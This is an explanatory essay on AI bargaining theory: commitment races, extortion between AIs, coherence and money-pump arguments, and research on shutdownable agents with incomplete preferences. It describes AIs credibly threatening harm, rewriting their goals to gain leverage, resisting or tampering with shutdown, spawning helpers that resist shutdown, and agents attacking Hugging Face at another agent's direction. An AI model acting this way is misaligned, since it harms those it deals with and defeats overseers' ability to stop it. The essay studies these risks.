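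One reader objected that people can't commit at all, because they can change their minds even after swearing an oath. The reader added that an agent that could enforce its own promises would be far more reluctant to make them. Kokotajlo agreed that people can't commit to whatever they like, but suggested that getting angry and seeking revenge on someone who murders your family is arguably a commitment you made at birth.

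Anger works like a commitment in one respect, since it makes retaliation likely even when retaliating no longer benefits the angry person. But people don't choose what makes them angry, and anger fades, so a person can't decide to become furious at any offer below 60% and stay furious. Anger can therefore deter an attack, but it is poorly suited to a commitment race, in which an agent must choose its demand and then bind itself to it.

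Next, suppose the AIs can bind themselves but nobody can see or predict the commitments. A waiting agent then doesn't know that its rival has locked in 60, so it asks for 50 as usual. The demands add up to 110, so the agents fight, and the one that secretly locked in gets only 10 against a rival that would have shared equally. This removes the motive for racing, although each agent may still misjudge what the other will ask for.

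An agent can keep another agent's commitment from influencing it by refusing to look. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Throwing the steering wheel out of the window is pointless if the other driver is wearing a blindfold and can't see it. But a driver who puts on a blindfold in full view has also made a commitment, because the other driver now knows that nothing they do will make the first one swerve, and if both drivers do this, they crash.

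The commitment race argument does not depend on updateless agents. The opening example doesn't use them, and ordinary agents that can bind themselves have the same reason to commit quickly. Updatelessness extends the problem to agents that have no device for binding themselves, or that never meet and only predict one another. DiGiovanni treats a resolution to choose updatelessly as another commitment.

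Expected-utility maximization matters less here than one might expect. The threshold of 0.25 comes from the expected-utility formula, but an AI that followed a crude habit, such as locking in a high demand whenever recent opponents gave way, would just as surely end up in conflict with a copy of itself. DiGiovanni's 2026 model of AI bargaining also does not assume expected-utility maximization.

The argument requires that agents can bind themselves in ways others can see or predict, and that they have mistaken expectations about what others will do. An AI could have the technical ability to bind itself without being especially rational. Mistaken expectations are a shortfall in rationality, at least on a demanding definition.

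### Extortion

An extorter uses the same power to bind itself to do harm if it isn't paid. Suppose T can spend 5 to damage something of V's, which would cost V 50, and T demands 30 to leave it alone. If T can't bind itself, V should refuse, because T would gain nothing by spending the 5 after V refuses. If T has bound itself, V loses less by paying.

An AI could make a threat credible, even one it would be worse off carrying out, by rewriting its own code or by handing the job to a system with fixed instructions. It might also carry out one threat, even when doing so leaves it worse off, so that later targets believe the next one. An AI that enjoyed harming its target would need none of this, but it wouldn't be an extorter in the strict sense, because it would be happy to do the damage anyway. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a statement that one will do such harm a warning, and kept the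 word "threat" for cases where carrying it out is worse for both sides.

If V gives in with probability q, T's expected gain from the threat is 30q − 5(1 − q) = 35q − 5, which is positive when q is above one in seven. T loses 5 by threatening a target it knows will never give in, which is why a reputation for refusing is valuable.

In 1984 Parfit described how ignoring threats can go wrong. Two people who can't hide their dispositions live on an island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he forces the other to work for him. The victim frees himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats. Then the bomber forgets this for a moment and demands a coconut. The victim refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit judged that it had been rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore that particular threat. A defender of updateless choice would judge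 the policy as a whole and call the refusal rational too. Kokotajlo's consequentialist would have remained a slave and would also hand over the coconut.

An agent that weighs each threat separately is therefore exploitable, and this can also harm other agents. Suppose T faces 100 targets and can't tell which would pay. If 20 would pay, T gains 20 × 30 − 80 × 5 = 200 by threatening all of them. The 80 who refuse lose 4,000 in total, while the 20 who pay lose 600. If only 10 would pay, T would lose 150 by threatening all of them, so it makes no threats. A population of imperfect agents may thus attract threats that a population of ideal agents would not, and most of the damage can fall on those who never give in.

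This reasoning works only if T learns of the refusal before binding itself. If T has already bound itself to punish every refusal, because it expected most targets to give in, the ideal refuser suffers anyway. So extortion can become a race too, with the target hurrying to commit to refusal and the threatener to punishment.

Outside enforcement can also protect agents who would give in to threats. Most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because the police pursue kidnappers. AIs that answer to no authority might lack that protection. They might also be harder to retaliate against than people, which is one reason Kokotajlo doubts that the rarity of brutal threats in human life is reassuring.

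T can't extort more from V than the harm it can threaten to cause. If T is vastly stronger than V, it may not need to bargain at all.

### Proposed ways out

Conditional commitments, an apparent remedy for commitment races, contain exceptions that a rival can exploit. If an AI commits to "I demand 60 unless you have already locked in a demand" instead of "I demand 60," the rival can win by locking in a demand first. An agent has to decide which exceptions to allow, and if it thinks long enough about the threats it might face, it may convince itself to make an exception for the most stubborn threateners.

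Yudkowsky has suggested a fallback for agents whose ideas of fairness differ. Each side makes a series of offers, each worse for itself than the last and slightly worse for the other side too, until the two series meet. The agents waste a little of the prize but avoid a fight, and neither gains by adopting a more self-serving idea of fairness.

DiGiovanni objects that a greedy agent might refuse to join the procedure. In the example, Friendly is an AI with good values and Clippy is one without them. Clippy opts out because it is confident that Friendly will back down without the procedure, and it expects Friendly to demand more with a safety net in place. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved without the procedure.

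Another proposal is to slow commitments down. A shared system, perhaps a blockchain or an international body, would record every commitment and make it binding only after a fixed delay, such as one minute. During the delay, each agent would submit a sealed decision to keep or cancel its commitment. Only the agent that committed later could make its decision depend on the other's.

Suppose that A registers a demand for 60 and B registers the same demand a second later, before seeing A's. B can then submit a sealed decision to cancel its demand if A keeps its own. A keeps its demand, so A gets 60 and B gets 40, instead of 10 each. The decisions are sealed because agents that could reveal theirs early would enter a new race to do so. Anyone who learns a decision in advance can therefore cancel the commitment it concerns.

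The delay protocol would remove the worst outcome but not the advantage of being first, since a one-second lead is worth 20 points to A. An agent that wants a reputation for ruthlessness could still keep its demand after coming second. It could also cheat by announcing its decision publicly and giving a trusted go-between the key to submit it. The largest difficulty is probably adoption, because the protocol only works if agents can't make equally credible commitments elsewhere.

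*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), offers a more optimistic answer. It mainly concerns AIs that bargain at a distance by simulating one another. It argues that they are under no time pressure, because each can refuse to simulate the other until it has finished thinking and made its own commitment. Each would then commit to demanding roughly half, and to a punishment that grows with the overlap between the demands.

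Suppose each side commits to 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus a further 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they lose 6% of the pie through a small misjudgment. Under the same rule, they lose much more if the misjudgment is larger. If both commit to 60%, each gets 20%, and if both commit to two-thirds, neither gets anything.

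A day after publishing, the writer put the chance that the solution works at 75%, citing the risk that an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced before committing. Three days later the writer reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, under which it yields to any rival that bound itself to an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, because the exception excludes rivals who would exploit it on purpose. But if agents reason this way, those that blindly issue ultimatums win, and the race begins again.

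The writer still defended graduated punishment, which keeps a small overlap from becoming a disaster. Safe Pareto improvements also aim to make failed bargaining less harmful. They are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. However, *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) cautions that the parties may not all prefer to adopt the same improvement.

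## The case that capable AIs will become more rational

Some researchers expect learned agents to come closer to ideal rationality as they become more capable. An inconsistent agent wastes time and money it could have spent on its goals, and these researchers argue that training, commercial demand or the AI itself will tend to remove the waste.

### The money pump

Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, in each case strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. It starts with C and a dollar. A trader offers it B in exchange for C and a penny, and it accepts. The trader then offers A for B and a penny, then C for A and a penny, and it accepts both times. The AI now has C again and 97 cents. After 33 rounds of these trades, it has C and one cent.

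Every trade was an improvement by the AI's own preferences, yet it would have done better to keep C and the dollar. It could foresee the trick and refuse to trade, but then it would not be acting on one of its three preferences. Such preferences can also cause waste without a trader. The computer scientist Omohundro pointed out in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would drive around in circles.

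Similar arguments exist for the other axioms. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI, argues for independence using a version of Allais's choices. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. In the article's example, a switch selects either the certain million or the 90% gamble, and it starts on the certain million. A coin is tossed. On heads the person gets nothing, and on tails they get the option the switch selects.

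Before the toss, the player chooses between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, prefers the second, and pays a penny to move the switch to it. If the coin lands tails, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and the player pays another penny to move the switch back. The player would have been better off leaving the switch alone, whichever way the coin landed.

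Beliefs can be inconsistent too. Someone who puts 60% on heads and 70% on tails should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and 70 cents for one that pays $1 on tails. Together the tickets cost $1.30 and pay $1, however the coin lands. Like Savage's theorem, this argument supports having consistent beliefs, but consistent beliefs can still be inaccurate.

### What the theorems conclude

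Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes agents that already satisfy the axioms, and money pumps are a reason to satisfy them. Together they support the conclusion that if an agent does not choose as if it were maximizing expected utility, some possible series of choices would lead it to give up something it values for nothing. Philosophers dispute whether this holds for every axiom. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites both Gustafsson's full set of money pumps and Petersen's rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from them.

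Even if the theorems hold, an agent that could lose money in some possible series of trades might never encounter those trades. Katja Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) describes a pressure toward coherence that may often be too weak to matter. To change in response, an agent would have to notice the inconsistency, expect losses large enough to bother with, see them as a reason to change, and be able to alter its preferences. An AI with circular preferences that paid a penny for each of three trades and ended up with C again might instead conclude that the three pennies were well spent, since it judged each trade to be good.

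Perfect coherence also takes too much computation to achieve. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Levine (2026) calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture. But limited agents might meet a weaker standard. Levine describes logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It treats each probability as the price of a bet, and no trader with limited computing time and limited money at risk can make unlimited profits by betting at those prices.

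Arbital adds that a powerful AI's remaining mistakes may be too subtle for humans to notice, so it would look coherent to us. Treating it as coherent may therefore help people predict an AI much smarter than they are. This is less useful for predicting how two such AIs would treat each other, because a rival of similar ability could notice mistakes that people miss.

An agent can be coherent without pursuing anything in the ordinary sense. An AI that twitches on the floor all day might have a utility function that ranks twitching highest. Grace thinks that real AIs are unlikely to end up like this, because an agent that becomes more coherent will probably stay close to where it started. Suppose an AI will sell a red ball for 10 blue ones and buy a red ball for 15, so it loses 5 blue balls each time it sells a red ball and buys one back. It is more likely to settle on a single price of 12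 than to start wanting something unrelated to balls. It then wastes less and gets more of what it already wanted. The argument seems sound for an AI that starts with recognizable goals.

### Training on long tasks

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward and makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Suppose a coding agent gets 100 steps for a job that takes 70. If it switches designs and has to redo 40 steps, it reaches the limit before finishing and gets no reward. Over many jobs, training should make such switches rarer.

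This route to coherence is stronger than the money pump because the agent doesn't have to notice its inconsistencies, want to fix them or be able to edit itself. However, the inconsistencies still have to lower its training score. Training would do little about inconsistent preferences that matter only in rare situations, and a high-stakes standoff with another AI is probably such a situation.

Soares (2023) argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that success on long tasks and goal-directed behavior are nearly the same thing. By "wanting" an outcome, he means bringing it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, regardless of the system's internal workings. An agent that switches targets at every setback won't finish a large engineering project, so an AI that does finish such projects must keep returning to some target.

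When Soares wrote this, AIs were poor at long tasks. By May 2026, according to Levine, they could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person around sixteen hours, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2019. If Soares is right, AIs should have become much more goal-directed over the same period. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) hypothesizes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success on long tasks, and reports that a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with performance on SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. This only weakly supports the hypothesis, because newer models are better at most things, which would make many pairs of tests correlate.

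Training might also produce a network that plans internally, even if the training method involves no explicit planning. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes this point against researchers who expect trained AIs to be bundles of competing habits. It argues that planning is a more flexible way to solve tasks than a collection of habits.

Competence on long tasks is evidence that an agent's beliefs are accurate. Levine reports a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel about agents that can handle a large enough family of goals with many steps. Anyone who could observe such an agent's choices across these goals could estimate how likely each action is to lead to each result in its environment. For goals that chain together *n* smaller ones, the error in these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so making the goals four times as long roughly halves it. The agent must therefore be acting on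 a fairly accurate picture of its surroundings, whether or not it is aware of one.

The case that capable AIs will become more rational supports expecting them to have accurate beliefs about an environment that behaves regularly. A rival AI is harder to learn about, since it may be predicting the agent in return and may have committed to a demand before the two met. An agent could therefore be excellent at engineering and still misjudge whether its rival will back down, and commitment races depend on this kind of error.

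### Whose goal the agent pursues

Training on long tasks gives less reason to expect an agent to have a single lasting goal, because the training reward is a poor guide to what the agent ends up wanting. Soares compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. Yet people want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and they invented birth control. He expects an AI's goals to be a similar mix of things that were associated with success in training.

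Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a system could be good at working out which actions would achieve X without wanting X, and would do equally well if asked how to achieve Y. In the comments on Soares's post, he argued that if a user can change an AI's goal by changing its instructions, the AI's skill at long tasks doesn't show that it has a goal of its own.

Another commenter suggested building a long project out of short requests, by repeatedly asking a model for the best next action. Soares had argued elsewhere that no one can write out a plan for a complicated project in advance, because the world contains too many surprises, and repeated requests get around this problem. The system would act like a long-horizon optimizer even if the model's only goal was to answer each question well.

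An incident from July 2026 fits Christiano's picture well. Hundreds of AI agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. According to Levine, they got this goal from another AI agent, not from a human. So agents can persistently pursue a goal they didn't start with. This means that an agent's work on a long task is poor evidence that it has a fixed goal, but the incident is still a reason to worry about conflict.

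The kind of reward also matters. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) report that current methods mostly reward final outcomes, which makes learning slow on long tasks. On extremely hard math problems, outcome rewards produced no progress, but their method, which rewards each segment of the work, did. It aims to leave the best overall strategy unchanged, so it should still favor agents that finish the job. But if human graders rated each hour of a six-month project, an agent might learn to care about the ratings. Developers could also reward an AI for refusing certain acts whatever the benefits. *Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that the usual pressure toward maximizing expected value doesn't apply in that case.

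### Commercial demand

AI companies have their own reasons to build agents that stay on task. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that AIs that act will outcompete AIs that only give advice, and that they will become more intelligent because they can choose which data to learn from and which outside tools to use. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly observe that companies are trying to make AIs more agentic because customers want this.

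This is a good reason to expect AIs to persist within a task. Someone who hires an AI to manage a construction project for six months wants it to return to the plan after every delay. But a company may sell the same model to thousands of customers with different aims, and each of them wants the AI to drop a project when they cancel it. Commercial demand therefore favors AIs that adopt and give up goals easily over AIs that keep one goal permanently.

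Customers may also want AIs that can make binding commitments. An AI that negotiates with a company's suppliers will get better terms if the suppliers can check that it keeps its promises. The same ability would make its threats more credible.

### Self-repair

An AI that can rewrite itself can remove its own inconsistencies without waiting for training to do so. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that self-improving systems would clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and come to act approximately like the rational agents of economics. A change to an AI's own software affects everything it does afterward, so the AI has good reason to understand itself before making one. Its future versions will make changes too, so it also has reason to state its goals explicitly.

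In his talk, Omohundro added that an AI that examines itself can go beyond fixing the weaknesses its rivals have found and punished, because it can also look for ones that nobody has exploited yet. He expects it to fix them all unless the repairs require too many resources.

Whether an AI should repair an inconsistency in itself depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose the inconsistency wastes 1% of the AI's resources each year, and fixing it would use 5% of one year's resources. The repair would take five years to recover what it used, so it makes sense for an AI with plans for the next century but not for one that only wants to finish this week's work. An AI with a long-lasting goal therefore has a reason to become coherent, but this doesn't explain how it got such a goal.

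An AI can also repair an inconsistency in more than one way. The AI in the money pump can become consistent by reversing any one of its three preferences, and which one it reverses determines whether it ends up liking A, B or C best. Its old preferences can't settle which one to reverse, because they rank each option below another. Two copies of the same AI might make different repairs and then compete over which option to bring about.

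*AI prediction case study 5* points out that the argument depends on AIs wanting to restate their goals as a utility function. Omohundro cited the $8 billion that people were spending each year on self-improvement as a sign that the drive to improve oneself is general. The critique replies that some people don't want to improve themselves, which should count as evidence against it. Neither observation is much evidence about AIs, because people can't rewrite their own minds. To restate its goals, a learned agent would have to find them among the same billions of numbers that its developers struggle to interpret.

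Self-repair needn't lead all AIs to the same decision theory either. In the predictor's coin toss, an AI that can modify itself beforehand has reason to become an agent that pays, but one that gains this ability only after the coin lands heads does not. Both can have consistent preferences and still disagree about when to pay, and they could similarly disagree about when to give in to a threat.

### Changing one's own goals

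Omohundro expected most AIs to protect their goals from change. An AI that loves books would resist being given the goal of burning them, because it would then destroy what it now values. He allowed a few exceptions, including one relevant to conflict that he credited to Carl Shulman. An AI might add a desire for costly revenge to its utility function and show this to its rivals, making them less likely to attack.

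Later writers have extended the idea to bargaining. Suppose two AIs must divide $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. One of them visibly changes its utility function so that it prefers no deal to any share below $80. A rival that hasn't done this then accepts $20, since the alternative is nothing. If both AIs do this, both get nothing, as when two AIs lock in clashing demands in a commitment race.

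If the AI demanded $80 without changing what it wants, a rival that could read its goals would know that it would settle for less. Changing its goals works because the rival responds to the goals themselves. The rival must therefore be able to see at least part of them, and must believe that the AI hasn't hidden a mechanism that will restore the old ones later. An AI so powerful that it needn't care how others respond would gain nothing from changing its goals in this way.

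This weakens the assumption that goals stay fixed. An AI that becomes better at pursuing its goals could end up replacing them, so its current goals may not be enough to predict what it will fight over later. Conflict-prone preferences could also arise this way, because an AI could deliberately adopt spite or unforgivingness to gain an advantage, even if it didn't inherit them from training.

The same ability could also help AIs make peace. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks could each agree to value both equally, and each could expect to get more of what it originally wanted than it would by fighting. But they might later meet a powerful third AI that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. If accepting would produce enough extra thumbtacks, both would accept, because they now value thumbtacks as much as paperclips. The AI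 that began by wanting paperclips would end up working against paperclips. It could have protected itself by committing in advance to refuse any change that was bad by its original goal, but its ally would then have had less reason to trust it.

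## The case that learned agents will not be expected-utility maximizers

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that a coherent agent can behave in any way at all. If so, pressure toward coherence would be little help in predicting what AIs will do.

### Whether coherence predicts anything

For any agent, we can list what it would do in every possible situation, where a situation includes everything that has happened so far. We can then define a utility function that gives one point for each action on the list and nothing for any other action. Over ten steps the agent scores ten points, and any other course of action scores less. A delivery robot that drives into the same wall every morning maximizes a function of this kind, and so does one that delivers every parcel on time. Knowing that a robot maximizes some utility function therefore doesn't help us work out whether it will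 deliver the parcels or hit the wall.

Shah objected to the inference that a very intelligent AI must have goals that it pursues in the world. He agreed that nobody would build a highly capable AI that made no use of what it knew, but this is a fact about developers and doesn't follow from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. He also expected an AI with an explicitly written utility function to pursue goals in the ordinary sense most of the time, because such a function would have to be fairly simple. The classic worry that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster is about these simple functions. If a function just lists acceptable histories of the world, a small mistake might do little harm, such as adding one history in which somebody stubs a toe.

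Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence rules out no behavior but thinks it still makes some behaviors more likely than others. Whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual beliefs and preferences, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits its actions. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

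In her example, Assistant-Bot signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave. The bot might have wanted this sequence. But if it wants the user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change, and so does whoever built it. Competition from more consistent bots might also push it to change.

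Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AIs will have goals in a strong sense. Humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and still fail Allais's test. She also allows that the pressure toward consistency might not apply to a system that has habits but no preferences, although its users could still push it that way. An AI that always values red balls more on Tuesdays can be coherent, but a user who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball will want to fix it if it buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday.

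Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied in a comment that Grace hadn't explained what these internal preferences are. Her closest attempt was a footnote that suggested identifying them by a tendency to favor certain outcomes across many circumstances, but that is a fact about behavior, so Shah's objection applies again. Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of a video game character. One can prove theorems about health points, and real people die if they take enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. Another commenter thought a points system for deciding whom doctors should treat first would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help with that, but he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximizing its health points.

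Models of bargaining use utilities to represent what an AI would give up to avoid a fight. Its past choices might reveal this even if nobody understands its internals. Ngo's objection seems more serious for claims about how an AI will behave in a situation unlike any it has faced, such as its first standoff with a rival of equal power, because there are no past choices to use as evidence.

Shah and Grace ended up fairly close in their exchange. Grace suggested that coherence arguments explain how an AI that weakly has goals might come to have them strongly. Shah thought this made sense, though he didn't know how strong the effect was. He considered the step from intelligence to having any goals at all weak, and he doubted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything. Developers now train agents on long tasks and reward them for finishing, which may well give them goals, but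 the evidence for this comes from facts about training, not from a theorem.

### Whether AIs would avoid exploitation

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, states the premises of the money-pump argument for expected-utility maximization. The first is that an agent that violates any of the four axioms can be money-pumped. The second is that advanced AIs will not be open to money pumps. If both are true, advanced AIs will satisfy the axioms and act as if they maximize expected utility. Bales adds a third premise, that knowing this about an AI helps people predict its actions, because the argument would not be useful without it. He rejects all three premises.

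He argues that no money pump supports the continuity axiom. Suppose an AI prefers A to B and B to C, but would take B over any gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and also to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. Each penny buys a lower risk of C, so the AI suffers no certain loss, though the payments may look foolish. An AI that saw some outcome as infinitely bad could have preferences like these.

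A swindler might tell such an AI that only a payment of £100 will prevent the infinitely bad outcome. Bales replies that the AI would ask whether the money could do more to prevent that outcome if spent elsewhere, given that the swindler is probably lying. This reply works well against swindlers but less well against extorters who can prove they have bound themselves to carry out their threats.

Bales weighs benefits against drawbacks in arguing against the premise that AIs will avoid exploitation. A money pump does harm only if somebody knows the AI's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the goods to trade. Satisfying the axioms also does not protect an AI against the usual ways people take advantage of each other, such as fraud, threats of force and the use of better information. This matters for arguments about extortion, because a perfectly coherent AI could pay a ransom whenever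 refusing would be worse.

Avoiding money pumps also has drawbacks beyond the computation it takes. The effort could go into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets better. And an AI with circular preferences might not want to repair them when it designs a successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it might give the successor a preference for A over C to break the circle. The successor would then pay to swap C for A, even though the original AI prefers C.

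Some successful institutions have circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three projects Z, X, Y, from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. If they form a company's board and decide by majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies with boards like this survive in competitive markets. The comparison with AI is limited, because a board takes few votes and its chair can control the agenda, while an AI might make thousands of trades a day with counterparties that search for its inconsistencies.

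The premise about prediction fails for the reason Shah gives. An agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, then a carrot, then the apple again hasn't fallen for a money pump if it wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three.

Bales still sees some use for expected utility theory in thinking about advanced AI. He thinks the danger of exploitation will probably push AIs closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in the situations they meet most often and where others are most likely to exploit them. But researchers can't get predictions from the theory until they narrow down what the AI might want, perhaps by studying current training methods or by assuming that its utility function is fairly simple. Their knowledge of its goals may then be more informative than the theory. He recommends using several models together, including game theory and looser ideas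 of what it means to have a goal.

### Options that the agent does not rank

Completeness is probably the easiest axiom to do without. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that the theorems usually cited in this debate do not state that agents lose out unless they maximize expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem don't mention losses at all. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, from inconsistent bets, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The Complete Class Theorem concerns strategies that are worse than some alternative in at least one situation and better in none, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. The case for completeness must therefore come from a money pump.

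An agent violates completeness if it has a preferential gap, which is different from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two piles of ten $1 bills will prefer whichever pile gets an eleventh, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

Let A be the egg with $10, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but doesn't rank either of them against B. It starts with A, and a trader offers B in exchange. The agent may accept because it doesn't prefer A to B. The trader then offers A-minus for B, and the agent may accept again. It now has the egg without the $10, although it could have kept both. If it decides each trade by a coin toss, it ends up with A-minus a quarter of the time.

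Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose something worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A will refuse A-minus and keep B. Following the rule never requires it to act against a preference, because it doesn't prefer A-minus to B. It ends up with A or B, each half the time, and never with A-minus. An agent with circular preferences would have to act against a preference to follow the rule, because each step of the pump offers it something it strictly prefers.

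In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends all four axioms as requirements of rationality. He argues that preferences shouldn't depend on the past, whereas an agent following Thornley's rule treats the same offer of A-minus for B differently depending on whether it once had A. Thornley replies that this matters little for predicting AIs. Even if it is irrational to make a plan and stick to it, an AI could do so, and it would then have no reason to fill in the gaps in its preferences. He adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps.

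Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a more general rule and proves that agents who follow it never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. This answers the objection that such rules work only when the agent knows exactly which trades are coming.

Another objection is that the rule makes the agent behave as though its preferences were complete. Petersen proves limits on this effect. All the gaps in the agent's preferences remain unless it encounters options it hadn't foreseen, and even then it is free to choose among at least as many options as it has groups of options that it can't compare with each other. He describes a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water and picks one arbitrarily. Once it starts walking toward the water, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred water all along.

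One reader replied that for safety purposes it doesn't matter which plans were acceptable at the start. Suppose an AI has a gap between a future in which people switch it off and one in which they don't. If it picks the second at random and then sticks to that plan, it may stop anyone from reaching the switch. This is a good objection to relying on gaps alone. Bales also suspects, contrary to Thornley, that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, since the agent with the album refuses A-minus just as an agent that preferred B to A-minus would.

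In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) responds to the worry about the switch by proposing to train AIs to have preferences only between futures in which shutdown comes at the same time. An AI that wants paperclips would prefer ten paperclips to five if shutdown comes on Tuesday in both futures, but it would not rank any future with shutdown on Tuesday against any with shutdown on Friday, however many paperclips each contains. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the AI would act as if certain that it could not affect when shutdown comes. It would then have no reason to use resources to delay shutdown.

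Developers can apparently train gaps of this kind into small models. In *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained two eight-billion-parameter language models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, by lowering the reward for repeatedly choosing futures of the same length. Before training, Qwen3 chose a longer future over a shorter one almost every time, and afterward it did so about half the time. The researchers then tested whether the models would give up some of their score for a later shutdown, which the training hadn't covered. The average probability of doing so fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen3 and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so was better in every respect, so it had learned something cruder than the intended preferences. The tests were multiple-choice questions about hypothetical scores,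 which are very different from a situation in which an AI could protect a project it had worked on for a month.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that agents like these perform worse. Suppose a game lasts two steps, but pressing a button extends it to five, long enough to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button. The agent Thornley wants presses it half the time, and would still do so if the longer game offered a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues measure performance relative to the game length the agent chose, so their measure doesn't capture this loss. If the loss carries over to real tasks, companies have a commercial reason not to train such agents. Incomplete preferences are possible and perhaps trainable, but that gives little reason to expect them in AIs whose developers weren't aiming for them.

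### Preferences over actions

An agent can also satisfy all four axioms and still refuse to do certain things, because the axioms don't restrict what counts as an outcome. For example, "we got the contract by lying" can be a different outcome from "we got the contract."

Suppose an AI negotiates with its company's suppliers. Honest bargaining would bring in a deal worth $7 million, and threatening to leak a supplier's files would bring in $10 million. If the AI's utility is the value of the deal in millions, minus 100 if it has made a threat, then honest bargaining has a utility of 7 and the threat has a utility of −90. The AI is a coherent expected-utility maximizer and useful to its company, and it doesn't extort anyone at these stakes. But it would make the threat if that brought in over $100 million more than honest bargaining.

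An infinite penalty for making threats would remove the exception, but it would also stop the AI from sending any email if every email carried a one-in-a-billion chance of being a threat by mistake. Such an AI's preferences violate continuity in the way Bales describes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) nonetheless defends preferences in which some considerations absolutely outrank others. A developer could avoid the email problem by having the AI refuse only deliberate threats, but would then have to teach it what counts as deliberate.

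Thorstad applies the same idea to shutdown, using his dog as an example. The dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it alone. But if Thorstad tells it to drop the thing, it would rather drop it than disobey. An AI could similarly prefer to keep working but prefer to stop when asked. Thornley's proof that many agents will resist shutdown assumes that an agent cares only about what happens next, not about whether it has tampered with its off switch. Thorstad argues that an AI that respected people's requests would also care about the tampering.

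Thornley questions whether developers can reliably teach this. An AI that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting shutdown, while one that avoids it by doing good work is not, and telling these apart takes a good grasp of what people want. Thorstad thinks an AI could get some such cases wrong without being so indifferent to people that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic request to stop. This seems plausible for clear requests. An AI negotiating with another AI would have more trouble, since even people disagree about when a firm demand becomes a threat.

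A negotiating AI that objects only to making threats itself could still build a second AI to make them. Cullen and colleagues concede that their own approach has a related gap, since it wouldn't stop an AI from creating helpers that resist shutdown, although the AI wouldn't use extra resources to hide them.

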